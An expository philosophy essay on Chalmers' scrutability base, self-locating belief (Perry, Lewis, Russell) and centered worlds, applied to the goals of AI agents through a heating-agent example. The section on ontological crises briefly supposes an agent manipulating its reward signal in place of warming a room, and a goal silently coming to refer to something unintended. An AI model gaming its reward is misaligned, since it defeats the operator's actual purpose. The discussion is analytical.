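# Indexical and self-locating information in a scrutability base for AI agents

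## What is a scrutability base, and why would an AI's goals need one?

A scrutability base is a limited class of truths from which an ideal reasoner could in principle work out all other truths. *Constructing the World* (2012), by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that such a base exists and can be fairly small. Most of its truths state, from no particular standpoint, what matter does, what conscious experience is like, and that there is nothing more. But Chalmers also includes a few truths that a thinker would express with "I" and "now". Philosophers call such words indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where.

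Goals can contain indexicals too. A person may want her own children to be safe, or a pain to stop now, and an AI agent may have the goal of serving its own operator from now on. Much as Chalmers asks about truths, we can ask how much a reasoner would have to know about the world to work out what such a goal refers to.

### Laplace's demon and the four parts of PQTI

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one moment, and can carry out any calculation. For this intellect, now usually called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". Chalmers keeps the idea that all other truths can be derived from some stock of basic truths with enough reasoning, but rejects Laplace's stock as too small. If quantum mechanics is indeterministic, the laws and the present state of the world may not determine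 who wins tomorrow's election. A demon that has never experienced colors might know all the physics without knowing what it is like to see red or that today is Tuesday.

Chalmers's remedy is to give the demon more information: the distribution of matter at all times instead of one, truths about experience, and the demon's own location in space and time. This makes the demon's knowledge of the future less impressive, since much of the future is now in the base. A base that contained every truth would be trivially sufficient, so Chalmers requires a base to be compact, meaning that its sentences use only a few families of expressions, such as physical or mathematical expressions. Fewer than ten families would be ideal, and more than a hundred would be too many. He also bars tricks like coding every truth into the digits of a single number.

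The demon itself causes a further difficulty. Presumably our world contains no such demons, and that is a truth no demon could know. Chalmers avoids the problem by having the reasoner take the base as a supposition about some world, which need not be the one the reasoner lives in. Two versions of the thesis matter here:

- Conditional scrutability: there is a compact class of truths such that, for any truth p, an ideal reasoner is in a position to know that if the truths in the class hold, then p.
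- A priori scrutability: the same, except that the reasoner can know this "if … then" statement a priori, with a justification that owes nothing to experience.

Chalmers' candidate for the base is PQTI. Its letters stand for four kinds of truth.

- P, physical truths: the particles, the laws, and the size, shape and motion of larger things. Example: the air molecules in a certain room have a certain average energy at a certain time.
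- Q, truths about conscious experience (the letter is for "qualia"). Example: a woman in that room has a feeling of cold with such-and-such a character.
- T, a "that's all" truth. Example: there is nothing over and above what the other parts of the base imply. A reasoner needs this to conclude that there are no ghosts, since a list of what exists does not by itself rule out something further.
- I, indexical truths. Example: it is now March.

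Chalmers illustrates the claim with an imaginary device called a Cosmoscope, which Donaldson's (2014) review of *Constructing the World* likens to a science-fiction version of Google Maps. Its user can zoom in on any region, have the experiences of any subject, and simulate what would have happened if things had been different. A "you are here" marker supplies the indexical truths. A reasonably intelligent person with a Cosmoscope could find out who Jack the Ripper was or whether there is life on other planets. The device only presents the information in the base in usable form, so the base is enough to establish whatever its user could find out this way.

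### Concepts without definitions

The project descends from Rudolf Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), which tried to define every concept using only logic and one relation of similarity between experiences. Such definitions nearly always run into counterexamples. The most famous is to philosophers' traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In Edmund Gettier's example, Smith has good reason to think that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has just sold the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

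Chalmers draws a positive lesson from this failure. Nobody has found a definition of "knowledge" that survives all such cases, yet a reader who is told the story without the word "know" can tell that Smith does not know. So a truth about knowledge can be scrutable from truths in other terms even if "knowledge" has no definition in those terms. This matters for AI because nobody is likely to find a definition of "human" or "harm" without counterexamples either.

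The reader's ability to classify cases reflects what Chalmers calls a primary intension, the rule that determines what an expression picks out in each scenario if that scenario turns out to be actual. A scenario is a complete way the world might be, for all one can tell by reasoning alone. The standard example is "water", which also appears in Chalmers' slides *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*. Reasoning alone does not reveal what the clear liquid in our rivers and lakes consists of. "Water" picks out H₂O if that liquid turns out to be H₂O, and XYZ if it turns out to be some other compound, XYZ. A speaker who knew no chemistry could have followed this rule, and on this account chemists did not have to change the meaning of "water" when they learned what water was.

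### When an agent's model of the world changes

AI agents may face the chemists' situation with their goals. An agent plans with a model of its environment, and its goal may be defined in terms of things in that model. A concept used to define the goal, such as "human", "my operator" or "reward", is a goal concept. A capable agent will sometimes replace its model with a better one, which may not include the things its goal concepts refer to.

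De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's new model of the world no longer contains the things its goal was defined over. His example is an agent that starts with classical physics and has to maintain a particular temperature in a given region. Its programmers specify temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The new model doesn't supply the input the goal requires, so the agent cannot plan until it resolves the problem. *Ontological crisis*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, compares this to a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the motives that depended on it. According to the entry, such a change in an AI system could also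 go undetected until something goes wrong.

One could try to avoid this problem by defining the goal entirely over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, and the reason seems right. Whoever builds a heating agent wants a warm room, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that. If the agent maximizes the signal, manipulating it may be easier than warming the room.

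So the goal has to be about things outside the agent, and the agent must find those things again in each new model. Scrutability offers a way to tell whether there is anything to find. Suppose the new model, however unfamiliar its vocabulary, can serve as a description of the world in base terms, or is detailed enough to imply one. If the goal concept is scrutable from that description, its primary intension returns a result for it, and there is a fact about what the concept picks out there. "Temperature" can refer to something in a quantum world, just as "water" refers to something in a world of molecules. De Blanc proposes a mathematical map from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and scrutability would give a standard by which such a map could be right or wrong.

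This is less than an AI developer would like. An ideal reasoner could work out the fact, but an actual agent might get it wrong or run out of time. In borderline cases there may also be no fact to work out, since Chalmers restricts the thesis to determinate truths. If the word "house" leaves open whether an unheated porch is part of the house, no amount of information about the porch will settle it. More worryingly, the agent's concept may differ from its operator's. An intension belongs to an expression as a particular speaker uses it, and Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that whatever gives an AI system's states their content will be to some extent alien to us. If so, the agent's goal could refer determinately to something nobody asked for.

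There appears to be no published work that applies scrutability to the goals of AI agents. The uses that Chalmers lists in his book's introduction are in epistemology, metaphysics and the philosophy of science, mind and language. De Blanc cites only one work, Hutter's on AIXI, and no philosophy of language. Anyone who applies scrutability to AI goals is therefore combining two separate literatures, and support for the philosophical thesis does not automatically carry over. Chalmers has since come closer to the subject. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about how to work out a system's beliefs and goals from its internal processes, which matters because a system that believes an earthquake has occurred is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. That task concerns which attitudes a system has, while scrutability bears on what the concepts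 in those attitudes refer to.

### An agent that heats a house

A small change to de Blanc's example introduces indexicals. Suppose an AI agent has the goal "keep my operator's house above 18 degrees from now on", where "my" refers to the agent. The agent runs on a trained model, which is defined by learned numbers called weights. Each running copy of the model, called an instance, has the same weights but its own inputs and context. A heating company could run thousands of instances, but this example needs only two, one working for Ana in her house and one for Ben in his.

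An ideal reasoner given all of P, Q and T, but not I, can calculate how warm each house is at every moment of its history from the motion of the air molecules. In a gas, the average energy of the molecules' motion from place to place is 3/2 × k × the temperature in kelvin, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Eighteen degrees Celsius is about 291 kelvin, which gives roughly 6.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. DeRosset (2015), in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World*, considers almost the same case, asking whether a Cosmoscope's user could tell if the weather "here" will be hotter tomorrow. A user who did not know that temperature is molecular motion could watch the scientists who discovered it.

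But deRosset doubts that this step is a priori. On the version of T that the review examines, the rest of the base implies every positive truth, where a positive truth is one that no addition to the world could make false. This rules out ghosts, because "there are ghosts" would be a positive truth and the rest of the base does not imply it. But T does not settle what temperature is in the same way. Suppose "temperature" means "whatever best plays the temperature role", that is, whatever best accounts for our sensations of heat and the other familiar effects. Then adding a hidden "caloric fluid" that played the role better than molecular motion would make it false that temperature is molecular motion. Other additions could make the denial false as well. Neither claim is positive, so T does not decide between them. People reject caloric fluid because the account without it is simpler, and deRosset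 sees no clear way to reason a priori from PQTI to the required kind of simplicity, though a different version of T might provide one.

In *The Frontloading Argument*, Heck raises a different objection to the same step, arguing that Chalmers' reasoning for it cannot establish its conclusion. That reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose a reasoner needs some evidence E to see that the base implies p. E can be moved into the "if" part of the statement, giving "if the base and E, then p", which no longer rests on E as evidence. Because a Cosmoscope would have shown the reasoner E anyway, E adds nothing to the base and can be dropped.

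So the a priori version is in some doubt, and Chalmers' theory of meaning, with its primary intensions, depends on it. The heating agent needs only the conditional version, because it can use everything science has found out about heat when it looks for its goal in a new model. deRosset accepts that the Cosmoscope argument makes a plausible case for this version, at least for truths someone could be in a position to know.

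The reasoner can go on to work out which buildings are houses, who lives in them, and which instance takes its instructions from whom. Suppose the results for one day in December include these:

| | 9 in the morning | 9 in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's house | 20 degrees | 17 degrees |
| Ben's house | 17 degrees | 20 degrees |

In the evening, Ana's instance of the agent should turn the heating on and Ben's should not, and in the morning the reverse is true. But the table and the whole description behind it are the same for both instances at both times. The weights don't help, since both instances share them. Finer measurements of the rooms or a full record of the company's servers wouldn't help either, because the description already includes them for both houses at every hour of the day. The agent still lacks two truths from I, such as "I am the instance that works for Ana" and "it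 is now nine in the evening".

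## Why can't a complete objective description tell you who and when you are?

People, like Ana's and Ben's instances, can have plenty of information about the world and none about their own place in it. Philosophers call information about which individual one is and what time it is "self-locating", to distinguish it from information about how the world is as a whole. Many of them came to take it seriously because of cases from the late 1970s, the best known of which takes place in a supermarket.

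### A shopper, a reader and two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a store. He pushed his cart along one side of a tall counter and back along the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up. Finally he realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and straightened the sack.

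Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". This belief is hard to report without the "I". "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we assume that he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well. Replacing "I" with a description doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Perry thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but has forgotten that he shaved and went to the A & P instead. Then his belief that the bearded philosopher is making a mess is false, while "I am making a mess" is true. Pointing to himself doesn't solve it either. If Perry saw his own reflection without recognizing it and thought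 "he is making a mess", he would speed up instead of stopping.

"Now" raises the same difficulty. A professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting believes all morning that it starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now.

So a belief with "I" or "now" in it can change what people do even if they learn nothing else of importance. But the shopper also lacked many ordinary facts, so his case leaves open whether learning a few more of them would have corrected his mistake. Perry's earlier paper, *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), describes an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he learns this way, he will not know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place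 is aisle five, floor six, of Main Library, Stanford".

Lingens may be able to work out who he is by reading that the only bearded man in a plaid shirt on floor six is Rudolf Lingens, and then looking down at his own shirt. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, accepts this and explains why it is no counterexample. Lingens already has a belief about what he himself is seeing. From the books, he learns that exactly one person sees such things and that this person is Lingens. His conclusion about himself therefore depends on a premise about himself that he didn't get from a book.

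The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out that this answer makes the defender rely on a theory of why the shirt helps, although the example was supposed to be clear to anybody. To restore the example, the defender would have to remove every description that Lingens could recognize as his own, which would leave a case that is not much like a man in a library.

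Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit. Unlike Lingens, whose books might leave something out, they know every truth about how their world is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. If either found out which god he was, he would know more than he does now, but he would not learn a new fact about the world. An instance of the heating agent with a full description of both houses but no input from either would be in much the same position.

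### The argument without the psychology

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that intuitions about such peculiar cases are a poor basis for a theory. The main argument doesn't depend on those intuitions, because it uses the two gods only as speakers, regardless of what they know.

1. Let D be a complete description of the gods' world in sentences without indexicals, with a date for every event.
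2. Each sentence in D is true whichever god utters it, and whenever he does.
3. "I am on the tallest mountain" is true if the manna god utters it and false if the thunderbolt god does.
4. So for one speaker in this very world, everything in D is true and "I am on the tallest mountain" is false.
5. Premises entail a conclusion only if the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are. So D does not entail "I am on the tallest mountain".

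The same steps with the speakers swapped show that D does not entail "I am not on the tallest mountain" either. Making D longer does not help, because any indexical-free sentence we add will be true for both gods or for neither.

It is hard to see how a private kind of self-awareness would tell each god who he is. The logician Gottlob Frege held that each person is aware of himself in a basic way that is open to nobody else. In *Frege on Demonstratives*, Perry sees no reason to believe in such private aspects, and notes that Frege would also need one for every moment to deal with "now". If D can describe the private aspects, it describes those of both gods, and each god still has to learn which are his. If D can't describe them, they aren't part of an objective description.

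The logician Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, turns this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Hume's Law is the thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is", and Russell derives it from a general result of which the case of indexicals is another instance. A model, in this setting, specifies what there is, what the words apply to, and a context: a speaker, a place, a time and a world. One model is a context-shift of another if they differ at most in the speaker and the place. A sentence counts as indexical if it is true in some model and false in a context-shift of that model. The theorem then reads:

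*If Γ is a set of non-indexical sentences and φ is an indexical sentence, then Γ does not entail φ, unless φ is true in every context-shift of every model in which Γ is true.*

For the proof, suppose the "unless" clause does not apply. Then some model makes everything in Γ true and has a context-shift in which φ is false. Since Γ is non-indexical, it stays true under the shift. The shifted model therefore makes Γ true and φ false, so Γ does not entail φ.

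The "unless" clause is needed because "Everyone is hungry" entails "I am hungry", since whoever speaks is included in "everyone". Likewise, from "All gods live on mountains" each god can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain". If every house a company heats has a gas boiler, each instance of its heating agent can deduce that its own house has one. Readers can therefore learn from an objective description whatever is true of all of them. But they can't learn from it whether they are the one god who lives on the tallest mountain, or the one instance that works for Ana.

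Russell defines "indexical" by how a sentence behaves, not by the words in it. "I am here now" is true in every context, so it counts as non-indexical, and any premises entail it. Lingens can say it truly on floor six, but saying it doesn't help him work out where he is.

The theorem as it stands does not cover "now". In Russell's system, an ordinary sentence like "It is raining" is true at some times and false at others, and it entails "It is now raining". A context-shift that changed the time could also change whether such premises are true, so Russell keeps the time fixed. She adds, however, that this depends on what one takes sentences to express. We may shift any feature of the context that plays no further part in determining whether what the sentence expresses is true. The sentences in D include their dates. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, calls such sentences eternal,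 since they express the same thing no matter who uses them or when. With eternal premises we can let the time vary, and the argument also works for "now". For example, "Ana's house is at 17 degrees at nine in the evening on this date", with the date filled in, is as true in the morning as in the evening, whereas "It is now nine in the evening" is true only at that hour.

Russell (2011) had already proved a theorem of this sort in *Indexicals, context-sensitivity and the failure of implication*, also with an exception for special circumstances. In her later book, she calls the informal version the Indexical Law, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, *Barriers to Entailment*, lists next to Hume's Law.

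The argument so far does not yet apply to Chalmers' base, because scrutability requires less than logical entailment. The story of Smith, Jones and the Ford does not logically entail that Smith lacks knowledge, but a reader can work out that he does. An ideal reasoner might be able to get from D to "I am on the tallest mountain" in a similar way.

I-truths seem to be different, and Russell's definition shows how. A logician can show that the Ford story does not entail "Smith does not know" only by reinterpreting the word "know", and a reader who understands the word can ignore that reinterpretation. But a context-shift changes neither the meaning of any word nor any fact about the world. Even "I" keeps its meaning, since it still refers to whoever is speaking. So a better grasp of the concepts does not help the reasoner derive I-truths.

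The point is clearest for the a priori version of the thesis. Suppose the manna god could know a priori that if D is true, he is on the tallest mountain. His justification would not depend on experience, so the thunderbolt god would have the same justification for a false conclusion, and an ideal reasoner would not trust it. The conditional version lets reasoners use evidence, so Lingens can work out who he is by looking at his shirt. But "I am wearing a plaid shirt" is itself an indexical truth. If he needs it to infer his name from the library's books, the base must include it or something like it.

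### Is "I" just another name?

Cappelen and Dever think the whole discussion rests on a mistake. Their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) aims to show that "there is nothing there" (quoted in de Ponte's *Demystifying the Myth*). Ofra Magidor's *The Myth of the De Se* (2015) is nearly as blunt. ("De se" is Lewis's term for beliefs about oneself as oneself.) Both say that the famous cases are ordinary examples of Frege's puzzle about two names for one thing. A reasonable person can accept "Mark Twain was a writer" and reject "Samuel Clemens was a writer" if they don't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man.

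Cappelen and Dever retell Perry's story in a way that doesn't depend on "I". A shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess. The shopper keeps passing Superman but can't find Kent. Then the shopper realizes that Superman is Kent, stops searching, and asks Superman to clean up after himself. As in Perry's version, a new belief changes what the shopper does, and swapping one name for the other would spoil the explanation.

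This is a good objection to Perry's argument from the shopper case. Ninan (2019), who defends the special status of "I", concedes in *De Se Attitudes and Action* that "I" plays no essential part in that argument.

Perry's replies vary in strength. In one, he says his critics attack a claim he never made. *Are There Essential Indexicals?* calls an indexical essential when it conveys information that another way of referring to the same thing would not. Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting "starts at noon". Then she looks at her watch, says it "starts now", and runs. Only the "now" lets Fred understand why she is leaving at that moment. Perry thinks there are lots of indexicals like this and can't see why anyone would deny it. Probably few would, but Cappelen and Dever can reply that "Superman" also conveys information that "Clark Kent" would not.

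De Ponte reports that Perry also replies, in his book *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, that Cappelen and Dever confuse two effects of swapping words. Replacing "I" with "John Perry" in "I am making a mess" doesn't change whether the sentence is true when Perry says it, but it does change how accepting the sentence affects a person's thinking and behavior. This corrects their description, but the parallel with names remains because Perry's restated principle holds for names too.

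De Ponte's better point is that the sceptics' method works on only one of two kinds of case. In the shopper's case, someone believes the same thing in two ways, but in other cases two people believe different things in the same way, and these have no counterpart with names. In Perry's 1977 example, David Hume thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", and a man called Heimson, who believes he is Hume, thinks the same words. Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, but if they both thought "Hume wrote the *Treatise*" instead, both would be right.

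De Ponte says that Cappelen and Dever count the Hume and Heimson example among the irrelevant cases. It may be irrelevant to a theory of why people act, but it is the most relevant case for scrutability. The entailment argument needs a sentence that, with the same meaning, is true for one speaker and false for another in the same world, and this example provides one.

Ninan looks for the difference in what people do. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear begins to chase Al. Both know what is happening and who everyone is, and both want the bear to leave. Al believes "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and this moves him to roll up. Ninan asks whether Betty could have a belief that is true in just the same circumstances and would move her to roll up too. She could think of Al as "you", as "Al" or as "the man in the red hat", but none of these would make her roll up.

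Al's case differs from that of Carl, who wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes it is in Elmira. Diane wants to visit it too. If she believes only that Samuel Clemens's grave is in Elmira, she may well go somewhere else. But she could also have the belief Carl would express as "Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira", and then she would go to Elmira as he does. Someone else can therefore have a belief that matches Carl's, in that it is true in the same circumstances and leads to the same action, but no one else can have a belief that matches Al's in both ways. Ninan suggests that a great many "I" beliefs lack a match and that beliefs without "I" always have one, though he presents this only as a plausible hypothesis.

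Cappelen and Dever answer that people with the same beliefs and desires can act differently because they have different abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man whose pants are on fire. He drops to the ground and rolls, but his friend, who has the same beliefs and desires, doesn't. On Cappelen and Dever's view, this is because only the man himself can directly make his body roll. They could say the same about Al and Betty. The dispute is still open, and according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this strategy will work for every action. But whether an agent needs an "I" belief in order to act is a separate question from whether it could work out the truth of that belief from an objective description.

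For the second question there is a more direct test. We can keep adding objective facts and see whether the gap closes.

If the shopper looking for Clark Kent had a complete record of where everybody has been, it would show a man with glasses going into a side street and the same man flying out of it in a cape. Anyone who understands how people use the two names could then work out that they refer to one person. Nobody could know every objective truth without knowing that Clark Kent is Superman, since that is one of them. This is why Lewis's case of the two gods has no parallel involving Superman. De Ponte notes that Cappelen and Dever call it "confusing", but even if it is, that doesn't supply a parallel.

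A complete objective description can occasionally leave open whom a name refers to, but only when the reference depends on the speaker's own position. If a distant planet had exact duplicates of everyone here, including a second flying man called "Superman", the description would include both men, and our shopper couldn't tell from it which one he or she had been passing in the aisles. The shopper would be missing self-locating information, namely which planet he or she is on.

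With "I", objective facts stop being enough much earlier. Suppose we tell Perry, as he follows the trail of sugar, the messy shopper's height, shoe size and cart number. In real life he would soon realize that he is the shopper, but only through beliefs like "My cart has that number". Without any such belief to start from, each new fact would help him no more than the last. Lewis's two gods know every objective fact, and neither knows which god he is.

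### Which objections would shrink the base?

Much of what the sceptics say could be true without removing any indexical truth from Chalmers' list. Magidor, whom de Ponte quotes, concludes that beliefs about oneself do not "require any special amendment of our general account of propositional attitudes". Perhaps when Perry discovered the torn sack, he came to believe something he already believed, only under a new guise, meaning a new way of thinking about the same person. In that case, no new kind of proposition is needed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the "I" guise would still differ from every guise based on a name or description, and a reasoner who has only names and descriptions still could not work out who they are.

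Ruth Millikan argued in 1990 that creatures could manage without indexicals. Each would have a special name for itself, such as "JP", which it used only in thoughts about itself as itself. "JP" would then replace "I" in the base. Knowing that JP is on the tallest mountain would tell the creature where it is, but only because "JP" functions in its thoughts as "I" does in ours.

Even if actions never depended on "I" beliefs, as Cappelen and Dever maintain, the scrutability base would not shrink. It would follow that some agents can act without certain truths, but not that they could derive those truths from the rest of the base.

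Robert Stalnaker objects that there could not, he suspects, be gods who know exactly which world is theirs and still wonder which god they are. On his view, a god who wonders this is unsure which world is actual, because there is a second possible world with the same mountains, manna and thunderbolts in which the two gods have changed places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker concedes that his approach needs haecceities, which are facts about which individual something is, beyond all its qualities. Some people are uncomfortable with positing such facts.

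If Stalnaker is right, Lewis's gods are impossible as described, and all ignorance is ignorance about the world. Even then, "I" would drop out of the base only if a reasoner could learn the missing fact without it. A description of qualities can't supply that fact, because the two worlds are alike in every quality, physical or experiential. We might name the gods and add "Alpha is on the tallest mountain" to the description, but a god who read this still wouldn't know whether he is Alpha. The base needs another truth, and the only one that seems to help is one the god could express with "I", or with a name that works like Millikan's "JP".

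The remaining objection is that there is nothing more to know. If a god who knows that the manna god lives on the tallest mountain thereby knows where he lives himself, then the gods lack no knowledge, and indexical truths are redundant. This would remove those truths from the base. But it would also mean that Lingens knows where he is once he has read that Rudolf Lingens is on floor six, and that the agent in Ben's house knows whom it works for once it has read the company's records. Cappelen and Dever's appeal to ability might explain why only Ana's instance can turn on Ana's boiler, but it does not make "I work for Ana" follow from records that both instances can read.

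## How do centered worlds add "I" and "now" to the base?

The company records that Ana's and Ben's instances can both read are like a map without a "you are here" dot. Lewis says that the library where Lingens is lost has plenty of books but no maps with such a dot, and that leaving it off doesn't make a map inaccurate. A centered world is like a map with the dot added. Philosophers write it as (w, i, t), where w is a possible world, i is an individual in that world, and t is a time. The pair (i, t) is the center.

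The idea comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose example Lewis retells. A cat with a dog behind it wants to get onto a roof. A set of possible worlds doesn't fully describe what the cat wants, because some worlds contain many similar cats, one of them safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws. Whether our cat wants such a world depends on which of those cats it would be. With centered worlds, we can say that the cat wants those with a cat on a roof at the center and fears those with a cat in a dog's jaws at the center. The same world can appear in both sets, but with a different cat at its center.

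An ordinary proposition corresponds to a set of worlds, those where it is true. A centered proposition is a set of centered worlds. "I am on the tallest mountain", for example, is the set

{(w, i, t) : i is on the tallest mountain in w at t}.

Every ordinary proposition has a centered counterpart, which contains each (w, i, t) whose world w is in the original set. Some centered propositions have no ordinary counterpart, because they include one center in a world and exclude another center in the same world. "I am on the tallest mountain" is an example, since it is true for one of Lewis's two gods and false for the other.

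Learning something rules out the centered worlds where it is false. An objective truth rules out either every center in a world or none, so it can't narrow the possibilities further for a reasoner who already knows which world is actual. Each god is therefore left with both (w, manna god, t) and (w, thunderbolt god, t).

Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, argues for centered worlds in another way. He wants a scenario for every hypothesis that reasoning alone cannot rule out. Let d be a full objective description of a world. Reasoning alone cannot rule out "d, and I am a philosopher" or "d, and I am not a philosopher", so each needs its own scenario. But d plausibly holds in only one world, so scenarios have to be finer-grained than worlds. In the words of the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, there is a centered world for each possible answer to "who am I?" and "when is now?".

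Chalmers makes the center optional. He thinks we cannot establish by reasoning alone that thinkers or time exist, so he allows scenarios with no marked subject or no marked time, and even an empty scenario in which nothing exists. On this view, people know "I exist" from experience. Anyone who thinks "I exist" is a priori can instead require a subject at every center. The choice makes little difference here, because anyone who asks what follows from a scrutability base exists.

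### What "I" and "now" pick out

The rules that serve as the primary intensions of "I" and "now" could hardly be simpler:

- "I" at (w, i, t) picks out i.
- "Now" at (w, i, t) picks out t.

All speakers share these rules, but the rules give different results at different centers. So Ana's instance and Ben's instance can use "I" with the same primary intension but refer to different instances.

What many other words refer to also depends on the center. In *The Foundations of Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers (2004) says that the primary intension of "water" picks out, roughly, the clear, drinkable liquid around the center. In a world with two planets, one with H₂O in its rivers and the other with XYZ, what "water" picks out depends on which planet the center is on. So a reasoner may need indexical truths to work out whether a sentence is true, even if it contains neither "I" nor "now".

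To apply these rules, we have to treat the centered world as a way things may actually be. Chalmers imagines a world in which David Chalmers is a mathematician and George Bush is a philosopher, and puts Bush at the center. If he considers this world as a way things might have been, his sentence "I am a philosopher" is false there, because he is a mathematician in it. If he considers it as a hypothesis about who and where he actually is, the sentence is true, because the person at the center is a philosopher. A sentence's primary intension gives its truth value under hypotheses of this second kind, which people need to consider when they don't know who they are.

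### Lewis's version and its unexplained relation

Lewis can do without centered worlds. On his view, what someone believes is a property, which the believer ascribes to himself. He takes a property to be the set of all possible beings that have it. A person who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in a world has that property or no one does, so this is an ordinary belief about the world. But living on the tallest mountain is a property that one god has and the other lacks. Heimson and Hume both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it.

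Lewis illustrates the problem of "now" with an insomniac who has lost track of the time one night in February 1978. The man can know everything about his life as a whole, including what happens at each minute of that night, and still not know that it is 3:49 a.m. Lewis therefore takes the believer to be a momentary stage of the person, and the stage at 3:49 doesn't ascribe to itself the property of being at 3:49. This makes Lewis's version equivalent to one with centered worlds, because any set of centered worlds corresponds to the property of being at the center of one of them.

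Holton (2005), in a class handout, points out that Lewis treats self-ascription as a primitive relation, so the content of a belief doesn't have to supply the "I". The worry is that this leaves the most important notion unexplained. Self-ascription can't just be ascribing a property to a person who happens to be oneself. Perry did that when he believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he went on pushing his cart because he didn't realize he was that shopper. We could add that people must ascribe the property to themselves *as themselves*, but this uses the notion we wanted to explain.

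Wüstholz (2017), in *De Se Beliefs, Self-Ascription, and Primitiveness*, argues that the most common explanations of self-ascription are circular, question-begging or otherwise problematic, and that it can only be understood as primitive. Jackson and Stoljar, in *Understanding self-ascription*, defend Lewis by separating his proposal about beliefs about oneself from his proposal about beliefs about particular things. They think the proposal about beliefs about oneself is central to his theory, and that the worries about a mysterious primitive come from the other one.

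Who is right makes little difference to the scrutability base. The same question arises for centered worlds, because we can ask why the center represents the believer instead of someone else in w. It does so because we have decided to use centers this way. Both devices keep track of which possibilities a thinker has ruled out, and neither explains how anyone thinks of themselves as themselves. Even from a full explanation of that ability, neither god would learn which mountain he is on.

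### Two sentences that locate the subject

A scrutability base consists of sentences, so we need sentences that do the job of the center. Chalmers covers these in the Sixth Excursus of the published *Constructing the World*, along with the "that's all" truth. They have the form:

- I am D₁.
- Now is D₂.

D₁ is an objective description that fits only the subject, and D₂ is one that fits only the present time. Chalmers specifies centered worlds in general the same way, with a full description of w followed by a sentence for i and a sentence for t.

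With these two sentences, a reasoner can derive other truths about itself:

1. I am D₁.
2. Now is D₂.
3. D₁ is F at D₂.
4. So I am F now.

The third line contains no indexicals, so an ideal reasoner can derive it from P, Q and T. For Ana's instance, D₁ could be "the instance running on such-and-such a server", with enough detail to exclude every other instance, and D₂ could be nine in the evening on that December day. From the objective description, the reasoner works out that the instance on that server takes instructions from someone whose house is at 17 degrees at that time. It follows that "my operator's house is at 17 degrees now". Since the goal was to keep the house above 18, the instance should turn the heating on.

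D₁ doesn't have to mention anything the agent cares about. If the manna god learns only that he is the one who throws manna, he can use the rest of the base to find out where he lives. Similarly, an instance that knows its server's serial number can use the rest of the base to find out whom it works for, even if the number is of no interest in itself. This is why a few indexical truths can settle many others.

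Chalmers allows only what he calls neutral expressions in D₁ and D₂. Roughly, an expression is neutral if a difference in surroundings could not make two speakers who are alike on the inside mean different things by it. "Philosopher", "friend" and "cause" are plausibly neutral, but "water" is not. The restriction makes sense because a description that used "water" would already depend on the center it was supposed to locate. Proper names generally aren't neutral either, so "the instance that works for Ana" is only shorthand for a longer description.

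### One model in Dublin and Singapore

Suppose a company runs one model as two instances, A in Dublin and B in Singapore. They have the same weights and have so far received identical inputs. These inputs include a full objective description of the world w and a notice that the Dublin instance should finish its job and the Singapore instance should stop.

Each instance can rule out being Ana, or an instance of some other model, because only A and B have received these inputs. "I have received these inputs" is itself a piece of self-locating information. If they also know the time, two centered worlds remain:

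- (w, A, t)
- (w, B, t)

Studying the description further will not rule out either centered world. "I am the Dublin instance" is true at (w, A, t) and false at (w, B, t). If A learned this, only (w, A, t) would remain, and A would know that it should finish the job. If the instances also couldn't tell whether it was noon or midnight, they would start with four centered worlds, and A would also need to learn something like "It is now noon".

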